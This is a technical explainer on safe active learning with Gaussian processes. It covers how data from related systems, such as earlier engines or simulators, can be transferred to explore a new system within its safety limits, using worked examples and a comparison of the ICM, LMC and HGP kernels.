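# Using data from related systems to explore a new system safely: transfer in safe active learning

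## Safe active learning and how far a system's own data reach

Safe active learning is a method for choosing measurements on a system whose behaviour is not yet known, when some settings would break a safety limit. An algorithm fits a statistical model to the measurements made so far, picks the most informative setting among those that look safe, measures there, and refits the model. Engineers use it on machines such as combustion engines, where measurements are expensive and an unsafe one can wreck the hardware. Sometimes a related system, such as an earlier prototype, a sister machine or a simulator, already has plenty of data. The model can then use those data too, which researchers call transfer.

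Suppose a carmaker has a new gasoline engine on the test bench and wants a model that predicts its hydrocarbon emissions from speed, load, air-fuel ratio and ignition angle. Such a model can later do the job of a physical sensor. Some combinations of the four settings overheat the engine, and the engineers know the temperature limit but not which combinations exceed it. *Learning how to safely explore dynamic systems* (Zimmer, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes this situation from practice at Bosch, where experts can usually name the critical temperature or pressure but do not know which inputs are safe. Bench time is also scarce, and prototypes are expensive.

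The engineers have a few measurements from settings they trust and a large stock of data from an earlier engine. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from this case in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*. They took 500 measurements from one engine and 20 safe ones from a related engine, then let the algorithm choose 200 more on the second. About 65% of the second engine's test data lay within the temperature limits, so a point picked at random from that data had roughly a one-in-three chance of falling outside them.

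The new engine is the target system, the earlier one is the source system, and the twenty starting measurements are the seed data. A setting x is safe when the safety function q(x) satisfies q(x) ≥ T for a fixed threshold T. Because the temperature must not exceed a limit, q(x) is the negative of the temperature. For example, "temperature at most 1" is the same condition as "minus temperature at least −1".

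### The model and the safe set

The standard model for both emissions and temperature is a Gaussian process (GP), which gives at every input a predicted value and a standard deviation for it. Before any data arrive the prediction is the same everywhere. Practitioners usually rescale their measurements to mean zero and variance one, so this starting belief, the prior, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Data pull the prediction away from the prior, and the kernel k(x, x′) controls how far the pull extends, because it gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. A common choice is the Matérn-5/2 kernel,

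k(x, x′) = (1 + √5·d/ℓ + 5d²/(3ℓ²)) · exp(−√5·d/ℓ),

where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is the lengthscale, the distance over which the correlation fades. The kernel equals 1 at distance zero, 0.52 at one lengthscale and 0.14 at two.

Now write z for the list of N noisy safety measurements and s² for the variance of the noise. Let K be the N × N matrix of covariances among the measured inputs, and k(x) the list of covariances between a new input x and each measured one. The prediction at x, given the data, has mean and variance

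μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ z

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x).

The mean is a weighted sum of the readings z. The variance is its prior value minus what the neighbouring measurements explain. The variance formula does not contain z, so once the kernel is fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where one has measured.

Engineers commonly set the kernel's lengthscale and the noise level to the values that make the data most probable, but this overfits when there are few data. In *Safe Active Learning for Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, Li, Rakitsch and Zimmer (2022) instead average over many plausible values, which takes more computation.

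An input belongs to the safe set when its prediction clears the threshold by a fixed number of standard deviations:

S = { x : μ(x) − β^(1/2)·σ(x) ≥ T }.

β^(1/2) is the safety margin. With a margin of 2, the model must give the input at least a 97.7% chance of being safe. *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out that this figure applies to a point drawn at random, not to one picked by an algorithm. If there are several limits, such as on pressure and temperature, the input must satisfy all of them.

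A single measurement is enough to show the rule at work. Let the threshold be 0 and the noise variance 0.01, and let the one measured value be 1, comfortably on the safe side. With a Matérn-5/2 kernel the formulas give:

| Distance from the measurement (lengthscales) | Kernel value | Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | μ − 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
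| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.64 | −0.53 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.85 | −1.19 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.99 | −1.84 |

The safe set ends about 0.37 lengthscales from the measurement. At 0.6 lengthscales, the best guess is still well above the threshold, but the uncertainty is too large to count the point as safe. If the reading had been 0.3 instead of 1, the safe set would have ended less than 0.09 lengthscales away. The safe set therefore grows in short steps, which get shorter as readings approach the threshold.

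### Choosing the next measurement

Within the safe set, an acquisition function ranks the candidates by how much a measurement at each would teach. The usual score is the predictive entropy,

H(x) = ½ log(2πe·σ_f²(x)),

where σ_f is the standard deviation from a second GP, the one for emissions. The logarithm rises whenever its argument does, so maximizing entropy just means picking the input where the emission model is least certain. *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (2024) writes the whole task in that form: maximize σ(x) subject to a cap on the probability that x is unsafe. Li and colleagues add the entropy of the safety model to that of the emission model, which lets a query earn its place by clarifying the temperature too.

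A known fault of entropy is that it tends to send queries to the border of the input space, where an input has neighbours on only one side. Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Decision-Making*, offset this with a score adapted from mutual information that is higher for queries that reveal more about the rest of the space. Zimmer and colleagues acknowledge the advantages of mutual information but use entropy because it is quick to compute. Under a safety constraint, this tendency towards the border is partly useful, because measurements at the edge of the safe set are the most likely to expand it.

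The loop runs as follows:

1. Fit the emission model and the safety model to all the data so far.
2. Compute the predictions over a finite pool of candidate inputs (10,000 in the engine benchmark) and drop every candidate outside the safe set.
3. Run the system at the remaining candidate with the highest score.
4. Add the new emission and temperature readings to the data, and start again until the budget runs out.

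Li, Rakitsch and Zimmer ran the loop with and without the constraint in step 2 on data from a gasoline engine, having set the temperature limit so that 80% of the training data were safe. With the constraint, 99.2% of the queries stayed under the limit, compared with 85.6% without it. On a one-dimensional simulated problem, the corresponding figures were 96.2% and 26.8%. These runs used recorded or simulated data, so an unsafe query could do no harm. Zimmer and colleagues also report a run on a real car, in which the algorithm varied engine speed and fuel-pump actuation and kept the pressure in the fuel rail below the 18 MPa limit throughout. *Autonomous Reliability Qualification of Ga2O3-based diode sensors via Safe Active Learning* (2026) applies the method to semiconductor devices.

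Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues first proposed safe active learning in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2015), for systems such as combustion engines and gas turbines. They identified the safe region with a Gaussian process (GP) classifier and used entropy to choose where to explore. They also proved an upper bound on the probability of failure and tested the method on balancing a pendulum. Later work at Bosch predicted the safety value itself instead of classifying inputs. These predictions indicate how far an input is from the safety limit, so exploration can approach the limit slowly.

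In the same year, *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for the related problem of safe Bayesian optimization, where the goal is to find the best safe input, such as the coolest-running setting or the one with the lowest emissions. The model can be badly wrong far from the optimum without harm, whereas active learning needs a model that is accurate across the whole safe region. SafeOpt therefore queries only inputs that might be the optimum or might enlarge the safe set, and picks the one where the model's prediction is most uncertain. The original algorithm maximized the same quantity that it had to keep above the safety threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) separated the two to tune a quadrotor's controller, because a controller can track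 its course well on average and still overshoot a limit.

### Why the safe set stays near the seed data

Both kinds of algorithm start from seed data and explore outwards. Li and colleagues proved a bound on how far they can explore. The proof does not use the acquisition function, so it also covers safe Bayesian optimization, as long as the safe set follows the rule above.

The theorem needs a kernel whose covariance fades with distance: for every δ > 0, however small, there must be a radius r beyond which k(x, x′) ≤ δ. The Matérn kernels and the RBF kernel (the bell-shaped one) qualify. A cosine kernel, whose values keep climbing back up, does not. Let v be the kernel's maximum value, which is at most 1, and suppose that ‖z‖ ≤ √N, a condition that data scaled to unit variance satisfy. Then for every δ between 0 and √v·s/√N there is a radius r such that any input x at least r away from all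 N measured inputs obeys

P(q(x) ≥ T | data) ≤ Φ( (Nδ/s² − T) / √(v − Nδ²/s²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In words, an input far enough from everything measured so far has a low ceiling on its probability of being safe, whatever the readings were. If that ceiling is below what the safety margin demands, the input cannot enter the safe set.

The proof takes only a few lines. Far from the data, each of the N covariances in k(x) is at most δ, so the list as a vector has length at most √N·δ. The noise term lifts every eigenvalue of K + s²I to at least s², and multiplying by the inverse can therefore stretch a vector by no more than a factor of 1/s². It follows that the mean cannot exceed √N·δ · √N/s² = Nδ/s², and that the variance cannot fall below v − Nδ²/s². As δ shrinks, the mean goes to 0 and the variance to v, which are the values the model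 started with. The prediction has returned to the prior. The probability of being safe is Φ((μ(x) − T)/σ(x)), and putting in the largest possible mean and the smallest possible variance gives the bound. (That substitution needs a numerator of zero or more. If T is higher than Nδ/s², the input has less than an even chance of being safe and fails any positive margin.)

Li and colleagues work this through on a one-dimensional toy function with two safe regions and all the seed data in one of them. There are N = 10 measurements, the noise variance is 0.01, the threshold is 0 and the safety margin is 2. Fitting a Matérn-5/2 kernel with v = 1 gives a lengthscale of about 0.1256. The theorem allows any δ below 0.0316; take 0.002. Then

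Nδ/s² = 10 × 0.002 / 0.01 = 2,

and the denominator is √0.996, or almost exactly 1. The ceiling on the probability is therefore about Φ(2), which is just what a margin of 2 requires. The kernel has dropped to 0.002 by 4.485 lengthscales, and 4.485 × 0.1256 ≈ 0.563. (The rounding does no harm: at that distance the kernel is really 0.00197, and the ratio comes to 1.97.) No input more than about 0.563 from the nearest measurement can count as safe, and the second safe region lies more than 0.7 from the first. An algorithm with these ten measurements will not go there, even though the region is perfectly safe.

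The distance depends on the kernel. An RBF kernel with the same lengthscale falls to 0.002 at a distance of 3.526 lengthscales, while the rougher Matérn-1/2 kernel reaches that value at 6.217 lengthscales.

The example is weakened a little because the radius also depends on N. With a hundred measurements instead of ten, and all else equal, δ has to be about 0.0002. The Matérn-5/2 kernel falls to that value at roughly 5.7 lengthscales, so the radius becomes 0.72, slightly more than the stated gap. The calculation therefore rules out reaching the second region with ten measurements, but not with any number of them. However, the radius grows only about as fast as the logarithm of N, and it is a worst case that assumes all the measurements affect the prediction in the same direction and from the same distance. In the one-measurement table, the safe set stopped at 0.37 lengthscales, far short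 of 4.485. Li and colleagues also find that GPs explore less in practice than the theorem allows, since the safe set hardly changed when they added more points inside the first region.

Sui and colleagues had derived a similar limit from a different assumption, that the function cannot change by more than L per unit of distance. If an input is known to have the value q up to an error of ε, then every input within a distance of (q − ε − T)/L must be safe, because the function cannot fall below the threshold T within that distance. Exploring those inputs certifies others, and so on until no new inputs can be certified. The result is the safely reachable set, and no algorithm with that knowledge alone can certify an input outside it. This set never crosses an unsafe gap, however narrow, since every input within a certified distance is safe. The GP rule does not guarantee this. Its safe set may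 extend over a narrow unsafe strip, and the theorem only limits how far the set can extend.

Ten readings from one side of a gap contain almost no evidence about the other side, so it is right not to run an engine there. A detached safe region, one separated from the seed data by unsafe inputs, therefore stays unexplored unless somebody supplies seed data inside it. Domain experts would have to provide a safe starting point in every such region, but they may not know that all of these regions exist. Detached regions can also be reached when an operator can stop the system before it fails, but many systems do not allow this.

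### When every unexplored input counts as safe

The argument works only if the prior itself fails the safety test, and the prior passes if the threshold is low enough. Li and colleagues state in a corollary that a suitable δ, and with it a finite radius, exists if T ≥ 0 and the margin is positive, or if T < 0 and the margin is greater than |T|/√v.

Far from the data, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is √v, so the lower edge of the prediction is −β^(1/2)·√v. If T is at or below that value, the prior alone is enough to pass the test, and every unexplored input counts as safe until a measurement lowers the prediction. With a margin of 2 and v = 1, this happens when T ≤ −2. The values in the last column of the table fall towards −2 but no lower, so a threshold of −2.5 would admit every row.

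Li and colleagues set this case aside as of no interest for safe exploration. It does not arise on their engines, where the normalized temperature ceilings are 0.5 and 1.0, giving T = −0.5 and T = −1. But T depends on how the engineer normalizes temperature, and a poor choice can produce the exception by accident. If an engineer normalized temperature using only the twenty seed measurements, all taken at cool settings and within a few degrees of one another, their standard deviation would be small. The real ceiling might then be five standard deviations above their mean, so that T = −5. With v still at 1, the model would classify every setting far from the seed data as safe before the first query, and the engine would be no safer than with random testing.

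A nonzero prior mean acts through the same mechanism, but deliberately. Li, Toussaint and colleagues give the example of a domain chosen so that its centre is safe. The prior mean of the safety function can then be set positive at the centre and negative at the boundary. Far from its data, the model will predict that inputs near the centre are safe and those near the boundary are unsafe. These predictions come from the engineer's opinion, so they are sensible if the engineer is right about the centre.

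### What a related system could add

Data from the earlier engine can do the same, with measurements to support it. Suppose a single GP models both engines. A setting that is far from every measurement on the new engine may still be close to measurements on the old one. If the model has learned that the two engines behave alike, the covariance between that setting and the old measurements is not near zero. The first step of the proof then fails, so the cap on the distance no longer applies.

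Li and colleagues show this on the same toy function. The target is q(x) = sin(10x³ − 5x − 10) + x²/3 − ½, and for the source they replace the term x²/3 with sin(x²). A GP trained on the target data alone cannot reach the second safe region. The joint model, which also uses the source data, includes that region in the safe set even though no target measurement has been taken near it.

Li and colleagues expect two gains from transfer. The safe set should grow faster, because the algorithm no longer has to expand it by a fraction of a lengthscale at a time and can choose queries that are informative about emissions. The algorithm should also be able to reach detached safe regions without an expert identifying them. For the carmaker, both gains depend on the new engine running hot at much the same settings as the old one. In the toy example, the corresponding similarity was guaranteed because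 Li and colleagues wrote both functions themselves.

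## Modelling the source and target systems together

A kernel can relate function values from different machines. To put two engines into one model, engineers add a label to every input, 0 for the source system and 1 for the target. A temperature reading from the old engine at setting x becomes a reading at (x, 0), and the same setting on the new engine is (x, 1). The two safety functions become one function of setting and label, and the joint model is a single GP over that function's inputs. In *Virtual vs. Real*, Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) used this labelling to tune the controller of a cart that balances a pole, with label 0 for a simulation and label 1 for a run on the hardware.

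### The joint posterior

Write z₀ for the source system's safety readings and z₁ for the target's, with noise variances s₀² and s₁². In the form that Li and colleagues use, the prediction for the target at setting x has mean and variance

μ(x) = vᵀ Ω⁻¹ (z₀, z₁)

σ²(x) = k((x, 1), (x, 1)) − vᵀ Ω⁻¹ v.

Here (z₀, z₁) is one long column of readings, and v lists the covariances between (x, 1) and every measured pair, source readings first. The matrix Ω has four blocks, with a semicolon between its two rows:

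Ω = [ K₀₀ + s₀²I , K₀₁ ; K₀₁ᵀ , K₁₁ + s₁²I ].

K₀₀ holds the covariances among the source readings, K₁₁ those among the target readings, and K₀₁ those between the two systems. The formulas are the same as for a single system, but applied to the combined source and target readings. In the engine benchmark, with 500 source readings and 20 seed readings from the target, Ω starts as a 520 × 520 matrix in which the target's own block is 20 × 20.

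The model transfers information between systems only through their covariances. If these are all zero, it splits into separate GPs (Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler, 2023, *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*). With nonzero covariances, a source reading near x adds a sizeable entry to v, so the distance bound on single-system exploration no longer holds.

### Emissions and temperature need separate joint models

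The carmaker has to build two of these models, one for emissions and one for temperature. Li and colleagues use a separate joint GP, with its own kernel parameters, for the quantity to be learned and for each safety function. A problem with three safety functions therefore needs four joint models.

Each measured quantity needs its own correlation between the two systems, because they can be alike in one respect and unlike in another. Suppose a new engine burns fuel much as the old one did but has a different cooling system, and the safety limit is on temperature. Its emissions will closely follow the old engine's, but its temperatures may not. If one correlation covered both quantities, the agreement in emissions would reduce the model's uncertainty about temperature, and settings would be accepted as safe on that basis. With separate correlations, an old log that records emissions but no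 temperatures improves the emission model and does not change the safe set.

Li, Rakitsch and Zimmer also modelled outputs and safety values separately in their earlier algorithm for a single system with several outputs. They used one joint model for the outputs and a separate GP for the safety values, and left merging the two to future work.

The source data can include points outside the target's safety limits. Engineers can run a simulator at any temperature, for example, and the readings beyond the limit help show where the target's unsafe region begins.

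### Three joint kernels

The remaining step is to choose the covariances. Three kernels are commonly used: the intrinsic coregionalization model (ICM), the linear model of coregionalization (LMC) and the hierarchical GP (HGP). The first two names come from geostatistics, where researchers predict several related quantities, such as the concentrations of different ores, across the same area. In the table, k, k₁, k₂, k₀ and k_g are ordinary kernels, such as the Matérn-5/2, evaluated at the two settings x and x′.

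| Kernel | Source with source | Source with target | Target with target | Assumption about similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | B₀₀·k | B₀₁·k | B₁₁·k | Both functions vary over the same distances, and one number says how closely they agree |
| LMC | sum of such terms in k₁ and k₂ | sum of such terms in k₁ and k₂ | sum of such terms in k₁ and k₂ | The functions mix several patterns and may share some more than others |
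| HGP | k₀ | k₀ | k₀ + k_g | The target is the source plus an independent difference |

**ICM.** The numbers B₀₀, B₀₁ and B₁₁ form the task matrix. The first and last are the variances of the two functions, and the task correlation is

ρ = B₀₁ / √(B₀₀·B₁₁).

When both variances are 1, the model amounts to writing the target as

q(x, 1) = ρ·q(x, 0) + √(1 − ρ²)·u(x),

where u is a function independent of the source but with the same kernel. With ρ = 1 the two functions are identical, and with ρ = 0 they are unrelated.

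The correlation has no units, so a source on a different scale does no harm in principle. Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, use the example of a source equal to 1.7 times the target minus 4. The true correlation is exactly 1, and a model that also fits each system's mean and scale can use such a source fully. (Estimating ρ from a handful of readings is much harder than defining it.)

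According to *Kernels for Vector-Valued Functions* (Álvarez, Rosasco and Lawrence, 2011), if both engines have noise-free readings at exactly the same settings, ICM's joint prediction for each engine is the same as the prediction from its own data alone. The task matrix is a factor of both v and Ω, so it cancels in vᵀΩ⁻¹, and the weights on the other engine's readings are zero. The source therefore helps only at settings where the target has no readings or noisy ones. This is a minor limitation in safe exploration, where the old engine's data are meant to cover settings that the new engine has not visited.

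**LMC.** A single kernel k forces both functions to vary over the same distances. LMC relaxes this by adding up several patterns, each with its own lengthscale and its own task matrix. Li and colleagues use two patterns, and the covariance between source and target is

w₁₀·w₁₁·k₁(x, x′) + w₂₀·w₂₁·k₂(x, x′),

where w₁₀ is the weight of pattern 1 in the source, w₁₁ its weight in the target, and so on. Further terms give each system some variance that it does not share. Two engines might have the same broad rise in temperature with load, a pattern with a long lengthscale, while the small ripples on top of it differ. LMC can give the broad pattern large weights in both engines and the ripples a weight in only one. ICM would have to strike an average over the two. *Kernels for Vector-Valued Functions* describes ICM as much more restrictive for this reason, although it is quicker to compute.

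**HGP** models the target as the source function plus an independent difference function g. Marco and colleagues treat the cost measured on the real cart-pole as the simulator's cost plus a systematic error. Two hardware runs share both the simulator's and the error's parts of the kernel, but a simulation and a hardware run share only the simulator's part, so no amount of simulation can remove the uncertainty about the error.

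Tighineanu, Reiss and colleagues (2021) proved in *Transfer Learning with Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* that, before any target data arrive, this kernel makes the source model's prediction the target's prior mean. The target's prior covariance is then k_g plus the source model's remaining uncertainty. An engineer who sets a positive prior mean at the centre of the domain does something similar by hand, but HGP gets the prior mean and its uncertainty from measurements.

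Dropping the source model's uncertainty and keeping only its mean saves computation, but Tighineanu and colleagues show that this makes the target model overconfident wherever source data are thin. This can change whether a setting is judged safe. In an illustrative case, the source model predicts 1.5 with a variance of 0.36, and the difference between source and target has a variance of 0.4. With a margin of two standard deviations, the lower edge of the full prediction is 1.5 − 2√0.76 = −0.24, which is below zero, so the setting is rejected as unsafe. Without the source model's uncertainty, the lower edge is 1.5 − 2√0.4 = 0.24, and the setting is accepted.

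HGP helps when the difference between source and target is simple. *Provable Accelerated Bayesian Optimization with Knowledge Transfer* (2025), which makes the same additive assumption for optimization, finds large gains if the difference is easier to learn than the target and source data are plentiful. The difference is simple for the toy function with two safe regions, where source and target differ only by x²/3 − sin(x²), which falls from 0 to about −0.51 as x goes from 0 to 1.

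### How similar the systems must be at a distant setting

The following example, with illustrative numbers that come from none of the papers, considers how similar the source and target must be for a distant setting to enter the safe set. Suppose that plentiful source data show that the source's safety value at that setting is exactly 1.5, and that the setting is too far from the seed data for any target reading to influence the prediction there. Let the threshold be 0 and the margin 2.

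Under ICM, let both functions have variance 1. Given the source value, the target has mean 1.5ρ and variance 1 − ρ². The setting enters the safe set if

1.5ρ − 2√(1 − ρ²) ≥ 0.

For positive ρ, squaring gives 2.25ρ² ≥ 4(1 − ρ²), so ρ² ≥ 0.64 and ρ must be at least 0.8. At ρ = 0.7, the best guess for the target is still 1.05, well above the safety threshold, but its standard deviation of 0.71 is too large for the setting to count as safe.

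Under HGP the source again has variance 1. The target's mean is 1.5 whatever the kernel parameters, and its variance is that of the difference, b. The condition is

1.5 − 2√b ≥ 0,

so b can be at most 0.5625. HGP has no separate ρ, but it implies one. The target's total variance is 1 + b, and its correlation with the source is 1/√(1 + b). At b = 0.5625 that is 1/1.25 = 0.8, exactly the figure that ICM requires.

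The same calculation for other source values gives:

| Source's safety value | Smallest ρ under ICM | Largest b under HGP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 2.25 |

The joint model needs an almost perfect match between the engines to accept a setting as safe on the new engine if it was only just safe on the old one. It therefore tends to accept the middle of a detached safe region first, and the edges only after the new engine has been measured in that region.

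The two kernels agree exactly only because the threshold is 0. With T = −1 and a source value of 1.5, ICM admits the setting once ρ reaches 0.49, whereas HGP requires an implied correlation of 0.62. As ρ falls, ICM's prediction for the target returns to the prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while HGP's prediction keeps a mean of 1.5 and its standard deviation grows without limit.

The source data also have to be close to the setting x. With a single noise-free source reading at x′, the relevant correlation under ICM is ρ·k(x, x′). For a reading of 1.5, this product has to reach 0.8. With ρ = 0.95 and a Matérn-5/2 kernel, it does so within about 0.48 lengthscales of the source reading. The GP's reach is still short with transfer, but the old engine's readings, which may be spread over the whole domain, can serve as starting points too.

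The calculation so far has not used the seed data, and under ICM they cannot help. The independent function u has the same lengthscale as everything else, so the seed readings give almost no information about it at the distant setting. The difference in HGP has its own lengthscale, which can be long. Suppose the new engine runs slightly hotter than the old one everywhere. Near the seed data the target's safety value is 0.5 below the source's, and the kernel k_g gives a correlation of 0.9 between the difference there and at the distant setting. The predicted target value drops from 1.5 to 1.05, and the variance falls from b to 0.19b, so b can be as high as 1.45 instead of 0.5625. LMC can do the same with a slowly varying pattern. This requires the further assumption that an offset measured at one end of the domain holds at the other, which nothing guarantees.

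### When the source is irrelevant

Suppose the old engine is unrelated to the new one, so the two safety functions are independent, each with variance 1. Ideally, the joint model would then discard the source data and behave like the single-system method.

LMC can model the source and target as independent by giving each its own latent function, which makes the products of weights in the cross-covariance zero. ICM can set ρ to zero, which stops source readings from affecting the target's predictions directly, but the two functions still share the kernel k. With 500 source readings and 20 target readings, the source determines the lengthscale. If the old engine's temperature varies more smoothly than the new one's, the lengthscale will be too long and the safe set will extend too far from each measurement, even at ρ = 0.

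HGP has no such setting. It adds the source with a fixed weight of one. As long as k₀ has to fit the source data, the only way to weaken the link is to make the difference larger. If the source and target are independent functions with variance 1, their difference has variance 2, so a good fit puts b near 2. The model then gives the target a total variance of 3, three times the true value. It also still predicts the irrelevant source value wherever the target has no data.

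Usually the extra variance keeps the safe set from growing by mistake. At a source value of 1.5, the lower edge is 1.5 − 2√2 = −1.33, and the setting stays out of the safe set. At a source value of 3, the lower edge is 0.17, and the setting enters it although its true chance of being safe is 50%. Values that high are rare in a function with variance 1. But with T = −1, a source value of 1.83 is enough to admit a setting whose true chance of being safe is 84%, instead of the 97.7% that the margin is supposed to provide. Target readings would correct the mistake, but only near the settings where they were taken.

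Li and colleagues give a general rule for when source and target are uncorrelated. If the joint kernel contains the ordinary single-system kernel as a special case, performance may fall back to that of the single-system method. Otherwise, the model may fail to represent the target properly and perform worse than that method. By this rule, LMC can fall back but HGP cannot. The fallback is not guaranteed, because even when a kernel can represent zero correlation, this still has to be learned from the data.

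One remedy is to make the weight on the source a free parameter. Tighineanu and colleagues include such a model, the weighted-source GP. It did better than HGP on one set of machine-learning tuning tasks, and they suspect the additive structure did not suit those data.

The kernels differ further when the source and target are negatively related. If the target were the mirror image of the source, ICM with ρ = −1 would predict it perfectly. HGP cannot represent this relation, because its covariance between source and target is k₀, the same as within the source. It would model the mirror image as the source plus a difference of variance 4 and keep predicting the wrong sign.

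Excluding negative correlations is only a small handicap. Hvarfner and colleagues recommend it because practitioners would not realistically pick a source they believed to be negatively related, while small samples can easily produce a negative estimate by chance. Lübsen and colleagues also assume that only positive correlation is reasonable. The case for excluding negative correlations is stronger when safety is at stake. If ρ is wrongly set to −0.8, a source value of −1.5, well inside the old engine's unsafe region, gives the target a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The lower edge of the confidence interval, two standard deviations below the mean, is then exactly 0, so the model certifies the setting as safe because the old engine overheated there.

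### Several sources

With more than one source system, the labels run over all of them and z, v and Ω grow, but the formulas for the posterior stay the same. The number of possible relations among the systems also increases, and the kernels differ in how they handle this.

With several sources, ICM needs a larger task matrix, with an entry for every pair of systems. LMC needs one such matrix for each pattern, and in Li and colleagues' version the number of patterns also grows, to one more than the number of sources. HGP can be extended as a chain in which the second source is the first plus a difference, the third is the second plus another difference, and so on to the target. This suits a series of prototypes, each a modification of the one before. The order builds in the assumption that the target is at least as strongly correlated with the latest source as with any earlier one.

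Poloczek, Wang and Frazier (2016), in *Multi-Information Source Optimization*, put the target at the centre instead, and every source has its own discrepancy from it. No order is needed. They also allow for groups of sources whose discrepancies are correlated, and this matters more for safety than it may appear. Suppose two simulators both give a value of 1.5 at the distant setting, and each equals the target plus an error of variance e, with the target's own variance at 1. With one simulator, the setting passes the safety test if e is at most 0.40. With two simulators whose errors are independent, each may have an error variance of up to 0.80, because averaging halves it. But if both simulators use the same faulty heat-transfer equation, their errors are the same, and the limit is still 0.40. A model that took the errors as independent would count one piece of evidence twice. (These numbers,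 too, are only an illustration.)

More sources also mean more parameters to fit. In a test with five sources, Tighineanu and colleagues had to fit 18 parameters at once for HGP, 23 for the weighted-source model and 33 for an ICM-type model. The flexibility to ignore a bad source requires more parameters, and there are few target data to fit them.

### What a linear correlation leaves out

All three kernels represent similarity as a linear relation between the two functions at the same setting, which Li and colleagues list among the limits of their work. A target can depend entirely on the source and still have no correlation with it. For example, if the target were the square of a source function that is as often positive as negative, ρ would be 0 and a joint model would transfer nothing.

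On a test bench, the new system is more likely to differ from the old one by a shift. For example, a new engine might have the same temperature map as the old engine, moved one lengthscale along the speed axis. The correlation between the two engines at any fixed setting is then the kernel's value at one lengthscale. For a Matérn-5/2 kernel this is 0.52, far below the 0.8 of the worked example, even though engineers would call the engines nearly identical. The correlation stays at 0.8 or above only if the map moves by no more than about 0.55 lengthscales.

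The correlation is also the same at every input if the component kernels have constant variance, as Matérn kernels do. A constant correlation does not suit two engines that match at low load but diverge near full load, where overheating is likely. *Constrained Bayesian Optimisation with Multiple Information Sources* (2026) computes a squared correlation ρ²(x) for each input from its kernel. However, all of the kernel's components are Matérn-5/2, so ρ²(x) is the same at every input before data arrive.

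Richer models exist for some of these cases. Convolution processes smooth each shared pattern by a different amount for each output, so one system can respond more sluggishly than another. Li, Rakitsch and Zimmer extend their theory to these models. For a distorted scale, Hvarfner and colleagues describe a transform that replaces each system's readings with values based on their ranks, which removes any distortion that preserves their order. If it were applied to safety readings, it would have to transform the safety threshold too. With twenty seed readings that are all on the safe side, the target's data include no ranks near the threshold to base this on.

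## Choosing source data and measuring how similar the systems are

In the worked example, a source value of 1.5 could admit a distant setting only if ρ was at least 0.8. To use that rule, an engineer needs source data from the right settings and an estimate of ρ precise enough to distinguish 0.8 from 0.5. The engineer can choose and prepare suitable data, but estimating ρ is much harder and may be impossible with the few target readings that safe exploration usually starts from.

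### Choosing the source system

The carmaker may have several possible data sources: a simulator, an earlier prototype, another unit from the same production line, or the new engine itself under other conditions. Li and colleagues tested the pair of related engines and also a single prototype that engineers had measured twice under different conditions.

An engineer can run a simulator as often as needed, but more runs do not reduce its systematic errors. A sister unit obeys the same physics as the target, but its log covers only the settings its operators used.

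Systems more closely related to the target tend to make better sources. One benchmark from Hvarfner and colleagues concerns the mix of training data for a 7-billion-parameter language model and uses results from two smaller models of the same family as sources. In the joint model they fitted to the real results, the correlation with the target was 0.94 for the 3-billion-parameter model and only 0.48 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model. By the standard of the worked example, only the 3-billion-parameter model would be a suitable source.

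Simulators can also be too optimistic. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) tests this in reinforcement learning by pairing each real environment with a deliberately optimistic simulation. Its method, Dejavu, certifies each candidate controller with data from the real environment. The bound on how much real data this takes rises as the gap between simulation and reality widens and as the candidate's margin in the simulation shrinks. Dejavu met its safety constraint in every environment reported, but only because it did not rely on the simulator for the final decision. A poor simulator therefore increased the number of real tests it needed without making it unsafe.

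### Matching inputs, units and limits

The joint model compares the two systems at the same setting x, so x must represent the same quantities on both. In the engine benchmark, the old engine's data had a fifth input, fuel cutoff, which the new engine's data lacked. Li and colleagues judged it irrelevant and dropped it. If a dropped input does affect temperature, source readings at the same four settings will differ, and the model will treat the differences as noise.

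In the data from the twice-measured prototype, two of the four inputs were noisy: the position of the camshaft phaser and the air-fuel ratio. Li and colleagues wanted to hold both constant, so they fitted a joint GP to all the data and used its predictions in place of the engine. (That GP was an LMC, so the simulated source and target are related in the way that transfer methods assume, which makes this benchmark somewhat easier than a real bench.)

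The source and target systems can have different safety limits. Li and colleagues kept source readings with normalized temperatures between −2 and 0.5, while the target's limits were −1.5 and 0.5. If one system has fewer safety variables than the other, they give it an extra constraint that always holds. But the measured quantities do have to correspond, so a log of coolant temperature is a doubtful source for a limit on exhaust temperature, even though both are in degrees.

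Rescaling each system's readings separately can cause large prediction errors. Suppose two engines are identical. The old one's readings average 600 °C with a standard deviation of 100 °C. The new one's seed readings, all from cool settings, average 450 °C with a standard deviation of 20 °C. At a setting where both engines reach 750 °C, the old engine's rescaled value is +1.5, but +1.5 on the new engine's scale means 480 °C. A model that equated the two scales would therefore predict a temperature 270 °C too low for the new engine, at the kind of hot setting the safety limit is meant to guard against. If the sensors are comparable, the simplest precaution is to rescale both systems with the same mean and standard deviation.

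### Unsafe readings and coverage

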